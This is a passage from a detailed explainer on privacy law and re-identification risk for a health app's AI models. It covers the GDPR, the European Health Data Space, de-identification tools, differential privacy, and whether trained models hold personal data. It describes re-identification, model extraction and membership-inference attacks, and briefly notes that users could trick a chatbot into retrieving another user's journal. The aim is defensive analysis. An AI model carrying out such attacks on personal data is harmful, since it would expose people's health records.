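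AI development produces many such copies. If the company saves a training file every month and Marta deletes her account in June, her data will still be in the five files saved from January to May. The company needs a deletion schedule for those files as well as for the main database.

#### Accuracy

Personal data must be accurate for its purpose, and the company must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. Accuracy is difficult to achieve with a risk score. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 EU users have depression, and the model flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,600 people and wrongly flag 3,600, so about 69% of the flags would be wrong.

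A prediction is not inaccurate merely because the predicted event does not happen. But if the app told all 5,200 people "You have depression", the statement would be false for most of them. The app should present the score as an estimate, explain how often such estimates are wrong, and let Marta correct the data behind it, for example if her sister wore the watch for a week.

The model may also be less accurate for some groups, such as an ethnic minority, and the company may need data on users' ethnicity to find out. Ethnicity is special category data too. The EU's AI Act separately permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Amendments to that Act, adopted on July 8, 2026, took effect on July 27, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). Legance (2026) reports that the negotiators kept the condition of strict necessity, so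 a company should first check whether synthetic or anonymous data would be enough.

#### Transparency

The company must tell users in plain language what it does with their data, why, on what legal ground and for how long. It must also name the recipients, or at least what kinds there are. Marta would not learn from a notice that mentions "personalised insights" that the app estimates her risk of depression. The screen where she connects her watch would be a better place to explain this, because she decides there whether to share the data. The Omnibus would add exceptions to the duty to inform people. The EDPB and EDPS supported less paperwork for small companies but wanted people to still receive relevant information when they need it.

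#### Security

Security measures must match the risk. Encryption and restricted access are obvious choices for the lookup table. A chatbot that can search the database creates further problems, because a user might trick it into retrieving somebody else's journal. Instructing the model to show only the user's own records is a weak defence. The server should limit the chatbot's access to the records of the logged-in user.

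After a breach, the company currently has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Council would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only if the risk is likely to be high. The EDPB and EDPS supported both changes in the Commission's proposal. A leak of journals about depression would almost certainly still have to be reported.

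### Impact assessments and processor contracts

The company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk. The GDPR lists large-scale use of special category data as one example of such processing. It sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale", but a model that scores 20,000 people for depression every night would probably qualify.

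The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to users and the measures against them. For the risk model, the company should consider what happens to someone who receives a high score by mistake, and whether a partner could see the score on a shared phone. It might then keep scores out of notifications. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the company must consult its data-protection authority before going ahead.

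The company must also have a written contract with any processor, including the language-model vendor when it only answers users' questions. The contract must require the vendor to

- follow the company's documented instructions and keep the data confidential and secure;
- use subcontractors only with the company's authorisation and on the same terms;
- help with users' requests, breaches and impact assessments;
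- delete or return the data when the service ends; and
- allow audits and supply the information needed to show compliance.

A vendor that also trains its own model on the journals needs its own grounds for that use under Articles 6 and 9.

These duties apply even if the vendor cannot identify Marta. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, accepts that rule but argues that processors that cannot identify anyone should have lighter obligations, provided that technical separation and audits support the claim. Lighter obligations could reward careful design, though they would suit a vendor that receives only averages better than one that receives journals.

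### Access and erasure

Marta can ask for a copy of her data, and the company generally has a month to reply. The copy must include her depression score, because it is information about her even though she never entered it. She can also ask where the company got her data, who received it and how long the company will keep it.

Marta does not have to explain why she wants the copy. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a dental patient wanted his records to prepare a claim against his dentist. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to a free first copy even though his reason had nothing to do with data protection. Marta could therefore request her sleep records for a custody dispute with Daniel.

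The Omnibus could weaken this right. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse abusive requests, but the EDPB and EDPS objected to treating a purpose other than data protection as a sign of abuse. The Council would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though KIberblick notes that the Council's press release leaves open how far this would go.

If Marta withdraws her consent, the company must stop using her data for that purpose. If she asks, it must also erase the data, unless it has another legal ground or an exception applies. One exception covers research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A study that has already published its results might qualify, but a risk model that the company retrains monthly on new files probably would not. The company must also pass the erasure request on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible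 or would take disproportionate effort. Her right to have her data's influence removed from the trained model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A score that only Marta sees, beside advice to sleep more, is unlikely to reach that threshold. The same score could reach it if someone used it to decide whether to insure or hire her.

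The company could be making an automated decision even if it only supplies a number and leaves the final choice to the insurer. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the agency. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it made no decision, and the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

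If an insurer relied heavily on Marta's score of 0.71, the app company would therefore be making the decision under Article 22. A contract can justify some automated decisions, but one based on health data requires either her explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the company would also need suitable safeguards for her. If it relied on consent, those safeguards would have to include letting her contest the decision and have a person review it. An employee who approves 500 scores an hour without looking at the records would not count as real human review.

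Marta could also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. A copy of the algorithm would not have been enough, since few people could understand it. For Marta, a useful explanation might be that going to bed an hour earlier for 30 nights would have lowered her score from 0.71 to 0.58.

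The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22. The EDPB and EDPS asked for clarification, and EDRi found that the member states' early draft had dropped the changes to the article's structure.

### The fine on Replika

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, applied several of these rules to Replika, a companion chatbot from the US company Luka. Users create a virtual friend, partner or mentor, and Luka promoted the app as a way to improve their emotional wellbeing. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It fined the company €5 million in a decision dated April 10, 2025, which it announced that May.

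The Garante found that, at the time of its 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal ground for each way it processed users' data. It also found the privacy policy inadequate. Luka had no way to check users' ages, although it said the service was not for children. Luka later added an age check, which the Garante still considered deficient. Luka had the right to challenge the decision in an Italian court.

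An app company must therefore match each use of data to a legal ground before it launches. One sentence in a privacy policy about "providing and improving our services" would not show whether the company relies on consent or a contract for Marta's chats, or what legal ground it has for training a model on them.

The fine leaves open how a company may train such a chatbot. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into the model behind Replika and asked Luka what training data it had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised the data.

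### The European Health Data Space

A newer law will require some app companies to share health data for research. The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, entered into force on March 26, 2025, but most of its rules do not apply yet. One part gives patients better access to their medical records. The other governs "secondary use", the use of existing health data for purposes such as research and policymaking, and expressly covers data from wellness apps.

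The company behind the example app would be a "health data holder" because it develops a wellness app and is the controller of its users' data. Companies with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt, though member states can extend the duties to them.

Suppose the Lisbon university wants to train a model that predicts relapses of depression from sleep data. Under the new system it would proceed as follows:

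1. The university applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up, and explains what data it needs and why.
2. The access body checks that the purpose is permitted. Training, testing and evaluating algorithms can qualify as part of health-related scientific research, including for AI systems and digital health apps.
3. If the access body grants a permit, the app company must supply the data to it.
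4. The university works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that records who uses the data. It receives anonymous data unless it can show that it needs pseudonymised data, and it never receives the lookup table.
5. The university may take only non-personal data out of the environment.

The last step matters for AI because the university will want to take its trained model with it. If someone could extract Marta's bedtimes from it, the university could not treat the model as non-personal.

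Companies can apply for permits too, so the app's developer could ask to use hospital records to improve its risk model. It would have to show that the work is scientific research intended to benefit patients or other users. Nobody may use the data for advertising, or to make job, insurance or loan decisions that harm the people concerned. Permit holders must not re-identify anyone or try to, and those who do can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

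The system does not depend on Marta's consent, but she will be able to opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and to change her mind later. Member states may override an opt-out for some important public purposes, such as responding to a serious health threat, but a company that wants to develop a product cannot use that exception. Opting out would not stop the app company from training its own model on her data, but the company still needs a legal ground under the GDPR to do so.

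Some would prefer a system based on consent, since many people will never learn that they can opt out. But people who volunteer for research often differ from those who do not, so a model trained only on volunteers could be less accurate for everyone else. The secure environment and the ban on advertising reduce the potential harm to uninformed users but do not give them a real choice.

The Regulation generally applies from March 26, 2027, but the main rules on secondary use start on March 26, 2029. Data from wellness apps is among the categories covered from that date, while some others, including genetic data, follow on March 26, 2031. Until March 26, 2029, the Lisbon university has to negotiate directly with the app company, and each needs its own legal grounds for any personal data it handles.

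## How easily can behavioural data be re-identified?

HIPAA's Expert Determination, the FTC's test and the GDPR all depend in some way on how likely someone is to work out who a record is about. Researchers have tried to identify people from activity records, heart traces and medical notes, with success rates ranging from less than 1% to about 95%. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker in each experiment already knew.

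Re-identification usually involves linking a record that is unique in its file to a second source that contains names. If the company has deleted a value needed for the match, such as the user's neighbourhood, a model may be able to infer it from the remaining data.

### A week of bedtimes

Suppose the example app's company rounds each bedtime of its 30,000 US users to one of eight equally likely time slots. On any one night, about 3,750 users fall into each slot. Over seven nights, there are 8^7 = 2,097,152 possible patterns. The expected number of other users who share Marta's pattern is 29,999 ÷ 2,097,152, or about 0.014. About 98.6% of users would have a unique pattern despite the rounding.

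Real bedtimes vary less because people have habits. Suppose instead that each user has a usual slot and keeps to it on 80% of nights. On the other nights, any of the remaining seven slots is equally likely. If the usual slots are spread evenly among users, the result is very different:

| Nights outside the usual slot, out of seven | Share of users | Other users expected to have the same pattern |
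|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 786 |
| One | 36.7% | 28 |
| Two | 27.5% | 1 |
| Three or more | 14.8% | 0.04 or fewer |

More than half of the users now have records that match those of many others. The irregular sleepers stand out, and the Fitbit research described at the start linked irregular sleep to a higher risk of a later depression diagnosis. A file like this could therefore give the least protection to the users whose sleep data is most sensitive.

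Regular habits offer little protection against re-identification in longer records. Over 30 nights, only about one user in 800 would keep to the usual slot every time, and each of them would share a pattern with about five others. Nearly everyone else would have a unique pattern.

Someone would still need an outside source, such as the watch manufacturer's records, to link any of these patterns to a named person.

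### Matching activity records

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used data from 14,451 people in a US health survey who each wore a movement monitor on the hip for a week between 2003 and 2006. The team imagined an employer that has its workers' names, demographic details and activity records because it runs a wellness programme. A health care organisation gives the employer a file of medical and activity records without names, and the employer tries to match its records to those in the file.

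To simulate this, the researchers added up each person's movement in 20-minute blocks. They trained a model on the blocks from Monday to Wednesday, labelled with each person's record number, which stood in for a name. They then gave it the blocks from Thursday and Friday without the numbers. The attacker also knew each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. These are the results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey:

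| What the attacker used | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| All six demographic facts and activity | 94.9% |
| The six demographic facts alone | 81.2% |
| Age, sex and activity | 32.0% |
| Activity alone | 5.9% |

Activity data alone identified people about 280 times better than guessing, but demographics contributed most to the result. Six demographic facts can greatly narrow the possible matches among 4,720 people, but many more people would share them in a large city. The experiment also assumed that everyone appeared in both files. When the researchers removed some people from each file, so that only 60% were in both, the score fell to 90.5%, and they expected a much larger drop with less overlap.

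When the attacker had the demographics, replacing the 20-minute blocks with daily totals hardly helped, and the model still matched 87.0% of adults. Without the demographics, the model matched only 0.23% from daily totals. The example app's company might therefore protect its users more by deleting their demographic details than by storing less precise step counts. Safe Harbor does not require the company to delete those six details, because none of them is on its list of identifiers to remove for people under 90.

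More detailed sensor data can reveal how a person walks. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) tested whether each person's walk was distinctive, as a step towards detecting changes in health such as a rising risk of falls. They used wrist monitors that took 80 readings a second. With three minutes of walking from each of 13,367 people, one model's first guess was right 34% of the time. The right person was among its top 1% of guesses, about 134 people, 96% of the time.

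Those tests used data from the same days for both training and testing. When the team trained on one day and tested on a later one, the best model's top prediction was correct for only 5.2% of 10,770 people. More walking data per person improved accuracy. With 30 minutes each, a model correctly identified 27% of 1,541 people on a later day, compared with about 11% in groups of 1,000 people with three minutes each.

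The example app is safe from this method because hourly step counts do not record how anyone's wrist moves. If a company kept the raw sensor signal in case it proved useful later, its users could be re-identified this way.

Some watches also record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, re-identified people from such traces with 85% accuracy. But the study had only 109 participants, and the method mistook 15.6% of unknown people for known ones. Such errors matter more in a larger group. If someone had traces from 1,000 named people, ten of whom were in an anonymous file, the method would recognise about nine of the ten but also wrongly match about 154 of the other 990, so roughly 19 in 20 matches would be wrong.

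*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) tested re-identification on sleep data closer to the example app's. About 600 first-year students had worn sleep-tracking rings and filled in weekly surveys. The researchers compared the ring file with the survey file, looking for rows with the same week, the same stress score and a similar amount of sleep. Only four rows matched. An attacker would have needed the other file from the same study, but the researchers used just three values per row.

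### Journals, chats and medical notes

Text is harder to compare with a database, because a model first has to turn it into facts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tried this on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with the program Philter, then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. They then found everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

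The model's overall chance of picking the right patient was at best 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% chance from guessing the most common value for each fact.

Its individual predictions were much better. It predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It scored 0.78 when predicting the borough from the stripped notes and 0.83 from the originals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so removing identifiers took away little of the information about where patients lived. It still scored 0.59 from the diagnosis alone.

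The attacker in this experiment had labelled notes from the same hospital system and a complete list of its patients, which few outsiders would have. But the attacker was weak in other ways. The model had 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the attacker made the final pick at random, whereas a real attacker could search the web for other details in the note.

Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. This extrapolation is unconvincing because a larger population would put more people in each matching group, making a random pick less likely to be right.

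A chat can reveal things the user never states. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that language models can infer sensitive traits from context. Marta's journal entry, "Daniel took the kids", does not mention a separation, but a model could easily guess that there had been one, even if Daniel's name were deleted.

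### Does software find every name?

Some of the clues in the New York notes may have been identifiers that Philter missed. Researchers judge programs like Philter by recall, the share of real identifiers that the program finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are identifiers. A program with low recall leaves names in the text, and one with low precision removes words that a researcher or a model may need.

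Both figures vary widely between programs, even on the same documents. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare et al., 2025) tested several programs on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists. Microsoft's free tool Presidio found 76% of the identifying words, and the language model Llama 3.3 found 99%. An older model, ClinicalBERT, found 93%, but about four-fifths of the words it flagged were not identifying.

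In November 2026, Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared a new open-source toolkit with existing programs. The toolkit runs a language model on a hospital's own computer alongside simpler detectors. One version aims to miss as little as possible and another to remove less ordinary text. The table gives recall first and precision second:

| Program | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries |
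|---|---|---|
| Burkin's toolkit, high-recall version | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |
| Burkin's toolkit, high-precision version | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| deid, a rule-based program | 97.3% / 72.6% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained model | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% / 59.2% | 28.8% / 96.4% |

Philter found the most identifiers in the discharge summaries but was well behind the best programs on the nursing notes, where more than nine in ten of its findings were wrong. Because the programs rank differently on the two sets, a company should test a program on a sample of its own text. Burkin also found that having the language model review its own findings was a mistake, because the model threw out about a quarter of the real identifiers.

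Burkin developed the toolkit being tested. Both sets of notes came from one Boston hospital, and their real identifiers had been replaced with invented ones. Scores for users' journals could be quite different.

A program that finds 98.9% of names can still leave names in many patients' journals. Suppose the journals of the Ohio clinic's 800 patients contain ten names each, and the program misses names independently of one another. The chance that it finds all ten names in one patient's journal is 0.989^10, or about 89.5%, so about 84 patients would still have at least one name in the file.

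These scores also depend on an answer key that people mark by hand, and people miss some identifiers too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight language models and two specialised programs on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. The language models flagged another 414 items, which the scoring counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers.

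Most were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, or the name of a building. After the team corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreements, the recall of the best model with a standard prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7% on those notes. Naming the hospital's own kinds of identifier in the prompt raised it to 98.0%. Because the ten notes were chosen for their disagreements, they don't show how common the problem is. The study also counted some details, such as staff names, that Safe Harbor allows a clinic to keep. Still, a company that reports 99% recall should be able to explain who made the answer key and how it was checked.

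Place names and unfamiliar personal names are particularly hard for de-identification models to find. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford, and none found more than 66% of the locations. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on notes with American identifiers did substantially worse when the names and addresses came from other languages and cultures. Training small models on more varied names helped. Without such training, the names left in a file could disproportionately belong to minority patients.

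### Are real attacks rare?

Companies that share data can reasonably reply that there are few documented cases in which an outsider re-identified people in properly de-identified health data. Attackers in the experiments also have information that real attackers seldom have. A law that treated every re-identification achieved in an experiment as likely in practice would block useful research for little benefit.

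The best-known cases partly support the reply. Palacios and colleagues cite one in which the researcher Latanya Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to hospital records from Washington State. The records had no names or addresses but included the hospital, diagnosis, attending doctor and ZIP code. Safe Harbor would have required shortening the ZIP code. Ghasemizade and colleagues mention two other cases, in which people linked Netflix ratings to a public film site and New York taxi trips to celebrity gossip. Neither involved health data or HIPAA's standards.

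However, the lack of documented attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that matched a de-identified file to its own customers would have no reason to publish the result. HIPAA's breach rule does not cover de-identified data, so the clinic that released the file would not have to look for such a match, and the patients would probably never find out.

The objection that the experiments assume too much is strong against Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because few outsiders have a hospital's full patient list, but it is much weaker for step counts. Na and colleagues had to recognise people from different days of the same week, whereas the maker of Marta's watch may already have the same days' counts under her name and would not need a model to match them. An employer's wellness programme could be in the same position. A contract can forbid the recipient to match the records,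 but that offers little protection if the file leaks to someone else.

### What the technical defences prevent

Differential privacy is the only one of the common defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to a calculation so that the result hardly depends on any one person. Imagine running the calculation on two files that are identical except that one includes Marta and the other does not. For any set of possible results S, the method M must satisfy

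Pr[M(file with Marta) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(file without Marta) is in S],

and the same must hold with the two files swapped. The number ε, epsilon, sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the two files would give the same results with the same probabilities, so nobody could learn anything about Marta from them, but the results would be useless for everyone else too. As ε grows, the noise shrinks and the guarantee weakens.

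Ghasemizade and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy. They used differential privacy to produce artificial versions of the students' survey data, then tested how well a model could predict stress from them. In the table, accuracy is the share of the variation in stress scores that the model explained. The middle column is calculated from the formula for an attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that Marta is or is not in the file:

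| ε | Highest confidence the attacker can reach that she is in it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.69 |
| No protection | No limit | 0.71 |

The researchers recommend ε = 5, which reduces accuracy only slightly here. But its formal guarantee is weak, since it allows an attacker to become almost certain. The argument for it is empirical, because real attacks usually fall far short of that limit. When the team tried one kind of attack on eight records at ε = 10, it did hardly better than guessing, though a single kind of attack on so few records is limited evidence.

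Noise can also distort particular findings even when overall accuracy looks fine. In the original ring data, an extra hour of sleep above a student's own average was associated with a stress score 0.90 points lower. At ε = 5, the difference shrank to 0.32 points. At ε = 1, it changed direction, so a researcher would have concluded that students were more stressed when they slept more.

Privacy loss also adds up across releases. If the example app released new statistics every month at ε = 1, the guarantee for a user included in all twelve releases could be as weak as ε = 12. A company that advertises a low ε should therefore state what period the figure covers and whether the guarantee protects a single day's record or all of a person's data.

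No row in synthetic data belongs to a real user, so the watch company cannot directly match Marta's step counts to a row. But the program that generates the data can nearly copy the record of an unusual person, such as the only user who goes to bed at noon. Synthetic data made without differential privacy offers no guarantee against this. How much accuracy is lost depends on which patterns the program reproduces, and rare patterns are usually lost first. Ghasemizade and colleagues also had to leave out written answers because their method handles only numbers, so it could not have produced a safe version of Marta's journal.

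Federated learning keeps the records on users' phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, which the company combines. The company's servers therefore hold no central table of bedtimes for an intruder to steal. The changes and the finished model can still reveal something about a user's data, so a developer may need to add noise to the changes as well. The noise reduces accuracy, and a model can also be harder to train when each phone holds data on only one person's habits.

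A secure environment, like the one the European Health Data Space will require, leaves the data unchanged and controls what people can do with it. The Lisbon university could train on Marta's real bedtimes there without losing accuracy. If the operator checks what goes in and out, the university could not copy her records or bring in a file of named step counts to compare them with. Small tables of results can still reveal who people are, so the operator has to inspect results before they leave. The operator could also apply differential privacy to the published figures while the university's model still uses the full detail inside the environment.

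## Is a model trained on personal data itself regulated?

The Lisbon university would leave the secure environment with a trained model, and the example app's company keeps its own models after users delete their accounts. The GDPR covers such a model if someone could reasonably use it to obtain personal data about the people whose records trained it. Under California's privacy law, an AI system can contain personal information. HHS has not said whether a model trained on PHI is PHI.

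### How a model retains a record

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the model's error on some of the training records. If thousands of records show the same pattern, the weights come to represent it. If a record is unusual, or the training file contains many copies of it, training can also reduce the error by fitting the weights closely to that one record. Researchers call this memorisation, and larger models tend to memorise more.

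Suppose the app's depression-risk model has 5,000 weights, and the company trains it on 60 numbers from each of its 50,000 users. That is 3 million numbers, or 600 per weight, which leaves little room to store any individual's data. Suppose the company also fine-tunes a language model on users' journals, which means training an existing model further. If that model has 8 billion weights and the journals total 100 million words, there are 80 weights per word. If the company adds new files every month without removing duplicates, it may also train the model on Marta's entry about Daniel a dozen times.

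Some simpler models keep training records by design. For example, a nearest-neighbour model scores a new user by finding the most similar past users, so anyone who copies the model also copies the past users' records.

Law professor Pesch (2025) writes in a submission to Germany's federal data-protection authority (*Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*) that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pretrained language models. Pesch adds that nobody can yet do this efficiently and systematically, or predict how much personal data a given model would reveal.

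### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction recovers the content of a training record. An attacker might type "Awake till two again" and see whether the fine-tuned model continues with "Daniel took the kids". Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, one failed attempt is weak evidence that the text can't be extracted. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) lists a test that estimates the probability of reproducing a target text within a set number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

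In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Someone who knew Marta's bedtimes and mood scores could enter the bedtimes into a model that predicts mood and compare the prediction with her real scores. Models are often more accurate for people whose data they were trained on, so a very close match suggests that her data was included. If the company had trained the model only on the Ohio clinic's patients, the attacker would learn that she was a patient there.

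An attack that is right more often on average can be less dangerous. Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 1% chance that Marta was in the training data, and tries one of two tests:

| | Flags people who were in the training data | Flags people who were not | Accuracy if half were in it | Chance that Marta was in it, if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Test B | 5% | 0.1% | 52% | 34% |

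Test B misses almost everyone, but its flags deserve much more attention. A company that reports only average accuracy could therefore overlook a serious risk to a small group, such as users with very unusual sleep. Small tests can also miss such people. The eight records that Ghasemizade and colleagues attacked may not have included anyone whose data the model had memorised.

### When a model is anonymous under the GDPR

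The main EU guidance on this question is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish data-protection authority requested. The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so authorities must assess each one. A model is not anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about people in its training set, for example by imitating one person's voice.

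For other models, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, for example by analysing its weights; and
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

This must be true for every person in the training set, taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The answer can depend on who has access. If the company published its fine-tuned language model, an unknown number of people could attack it in unknown ways. An authority might accept less testing if only a few employees could use the model.

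The company has to support any claim of anonymity with evidence. The EDPB says authorities should ideally look for records of:

- the impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer;
- the sources of the training data, and what the company did to make people from each source harder to identify;
- the amount of training data relative to the number of weights, and how this affects the model;
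- who tested the model, when and how, and what they found; and
- what the company told customers and users about the remaining risks.

None of these is conclusive alone. Authorities should also check whether the company used effective privacy-preserving methods in training, such as differential privacy. Passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the company anonymised the model effectively, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty, even if nobody has ever extracted a record from the model.

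The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation cites the 2024 opinion without withdrawing it, but updates the general criteria for anonymity from 2014 that authorities were to apply under that opinion. The draft also covers membership inference, with the example of someone who works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a particular person belongs to a rowing club.

The company could apply the EDPB's with-and-without test to its risk model by entering Marta's bedtimes into two versions, one trained with her records and one without. Similar scores, such as 0.71 and 0.70, would suggest that the model had learned mainly from other people, while a large gap, such as 0.71 and 0.45, would suggest that it relied heavily on her records. The company would need to repeat this for many users, including those with the most unusual sleep patterns, because the opinion requires the risk to be insignificant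 for each user.

The Court decided *EDPS v SRB* nine months after the opinion. If its reasoning applies to models, the same model could be personal data for the developer that holds its weights and anonymous for a clinic in Lyon that can only submit bedtimes and receive scores. The clinic would still handle personal data whenever it entered a patient's bedtimes.

### If the company trained the model unlawfully

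Suppose the company trained its model on EU users' moods without their explicit consent. The EDPB sets out three scenarios:

| What happens next | Effect on the later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the same company uses it | The authority decides case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test and may make the later use unlawful too |
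| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | The second company must make an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model, including the source of the data and any finding by an authority or court |
| The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, but it does apply to any personal data that people enter while using it |

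In the third scenario, the authority can still penalise the company for the unlawful training, even though the company later cleaned up the model. It can fine the company or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If erasing only that data is not possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem, the risks to users, the seriousness of the breach and the cost. An order to erase the model would resemble the FTC's order against the maker of Kurbo.

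The opinion discusses legitimate interests at length but leaves out the rules on special category data, which makes it less useful for health apps. Those rules cover the example app's mood scores.

### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data-protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) took a much more permissive position. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) concluded that language models do not store personal data. Under this view, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and people could not demand access to the model or erasure from it. They could still exercise those rights over what users typed into a chatbot and what it replied. Unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

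Hamburg's first argument began with how language models split text into short pieces called tokens. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", and none of these tokens identifies anyone. Training adjusts numbers that represent how the tokens relate to one another, so the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority saw this as a pattern in the language, unlike a vehicle number or an exam answer, which is linked to a particular person.

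A compressed file is personal data if someone can open it, even though it does not contain the name "Mia Müller" in readable form, so this argument would wrongly exclude it. The authority anticipated a similar comparison with encryption and replied that a key restores an encrypted text in full, while nothing can restore a model's entire training set. That is true, but the GDPR protects each person, so a model that can reproduce Marta's journal is a problem for her even if it cannot reproduce anyone else's. The EDPB's opinion accepts that information can relate to a person even when a model stores it only as statistical relationships.

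The second argument was stronger. Extracting data takes skill and time, and an attacker without the training data often cannot tell a memorised fact from an invented one. The HmbBfDI thought that extraction might take disproportionate effort and might be illegal in Germany. Under the GDPR, either could mean that the method does not count. But an attacker may be able to verify a fact without the training data. Daniel could recognise Marta's journal entry at once, and a stranger could check a name or telephone number online. Pesch points out that a prompt as simple as "Who is…" can extract training data. The EDPB now expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper.

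Hamburg's reasoning suits the small risk model better than the language models it was about, because the risk model's weights probably do represent general patterns in sleep and mood. The company would still have to test this and could not rely on how the model stores numbers.

Others doubted the authority's conclusion. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called it "controversial". Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority explicitly abandoned its view at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. The HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes the EDPB's opinion as replacing the Hamburg paper. The authority helped draft that opinion but still objects that companies can hardly prove that a large language model was trained lawfully, because most of the training data comes from the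 open internet.

The same annual report includes a case with similar reasoning. Hamburg's police are using footage from two public squares to train software that detects dangerous behaviour. The research institute developing it told the authority that the model stores only abstract parameters and that the local footage is a very small share of the training data, so nobody could practically reconstruct a scene. The authority had no serious objections. However, the small share is weak evidence that any one person's data can't be recovered, because a model can memorise a rare or repeated record even from a very large dataset.

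Opinion in Germany remains divided. The federal data-protection authority consulted the public in summer 2025 and evaluated 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. Bortnikov and Gosten, who work at the authority, report that a sixth of respondents thought language models were always anonymous, a sixth thought they never were, and two-thirds wanted a decision based on risk.

### California's AB 1008

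California reached the opposite conclusion from Hamburg within months. AB 1008, in force since January 1, 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information".

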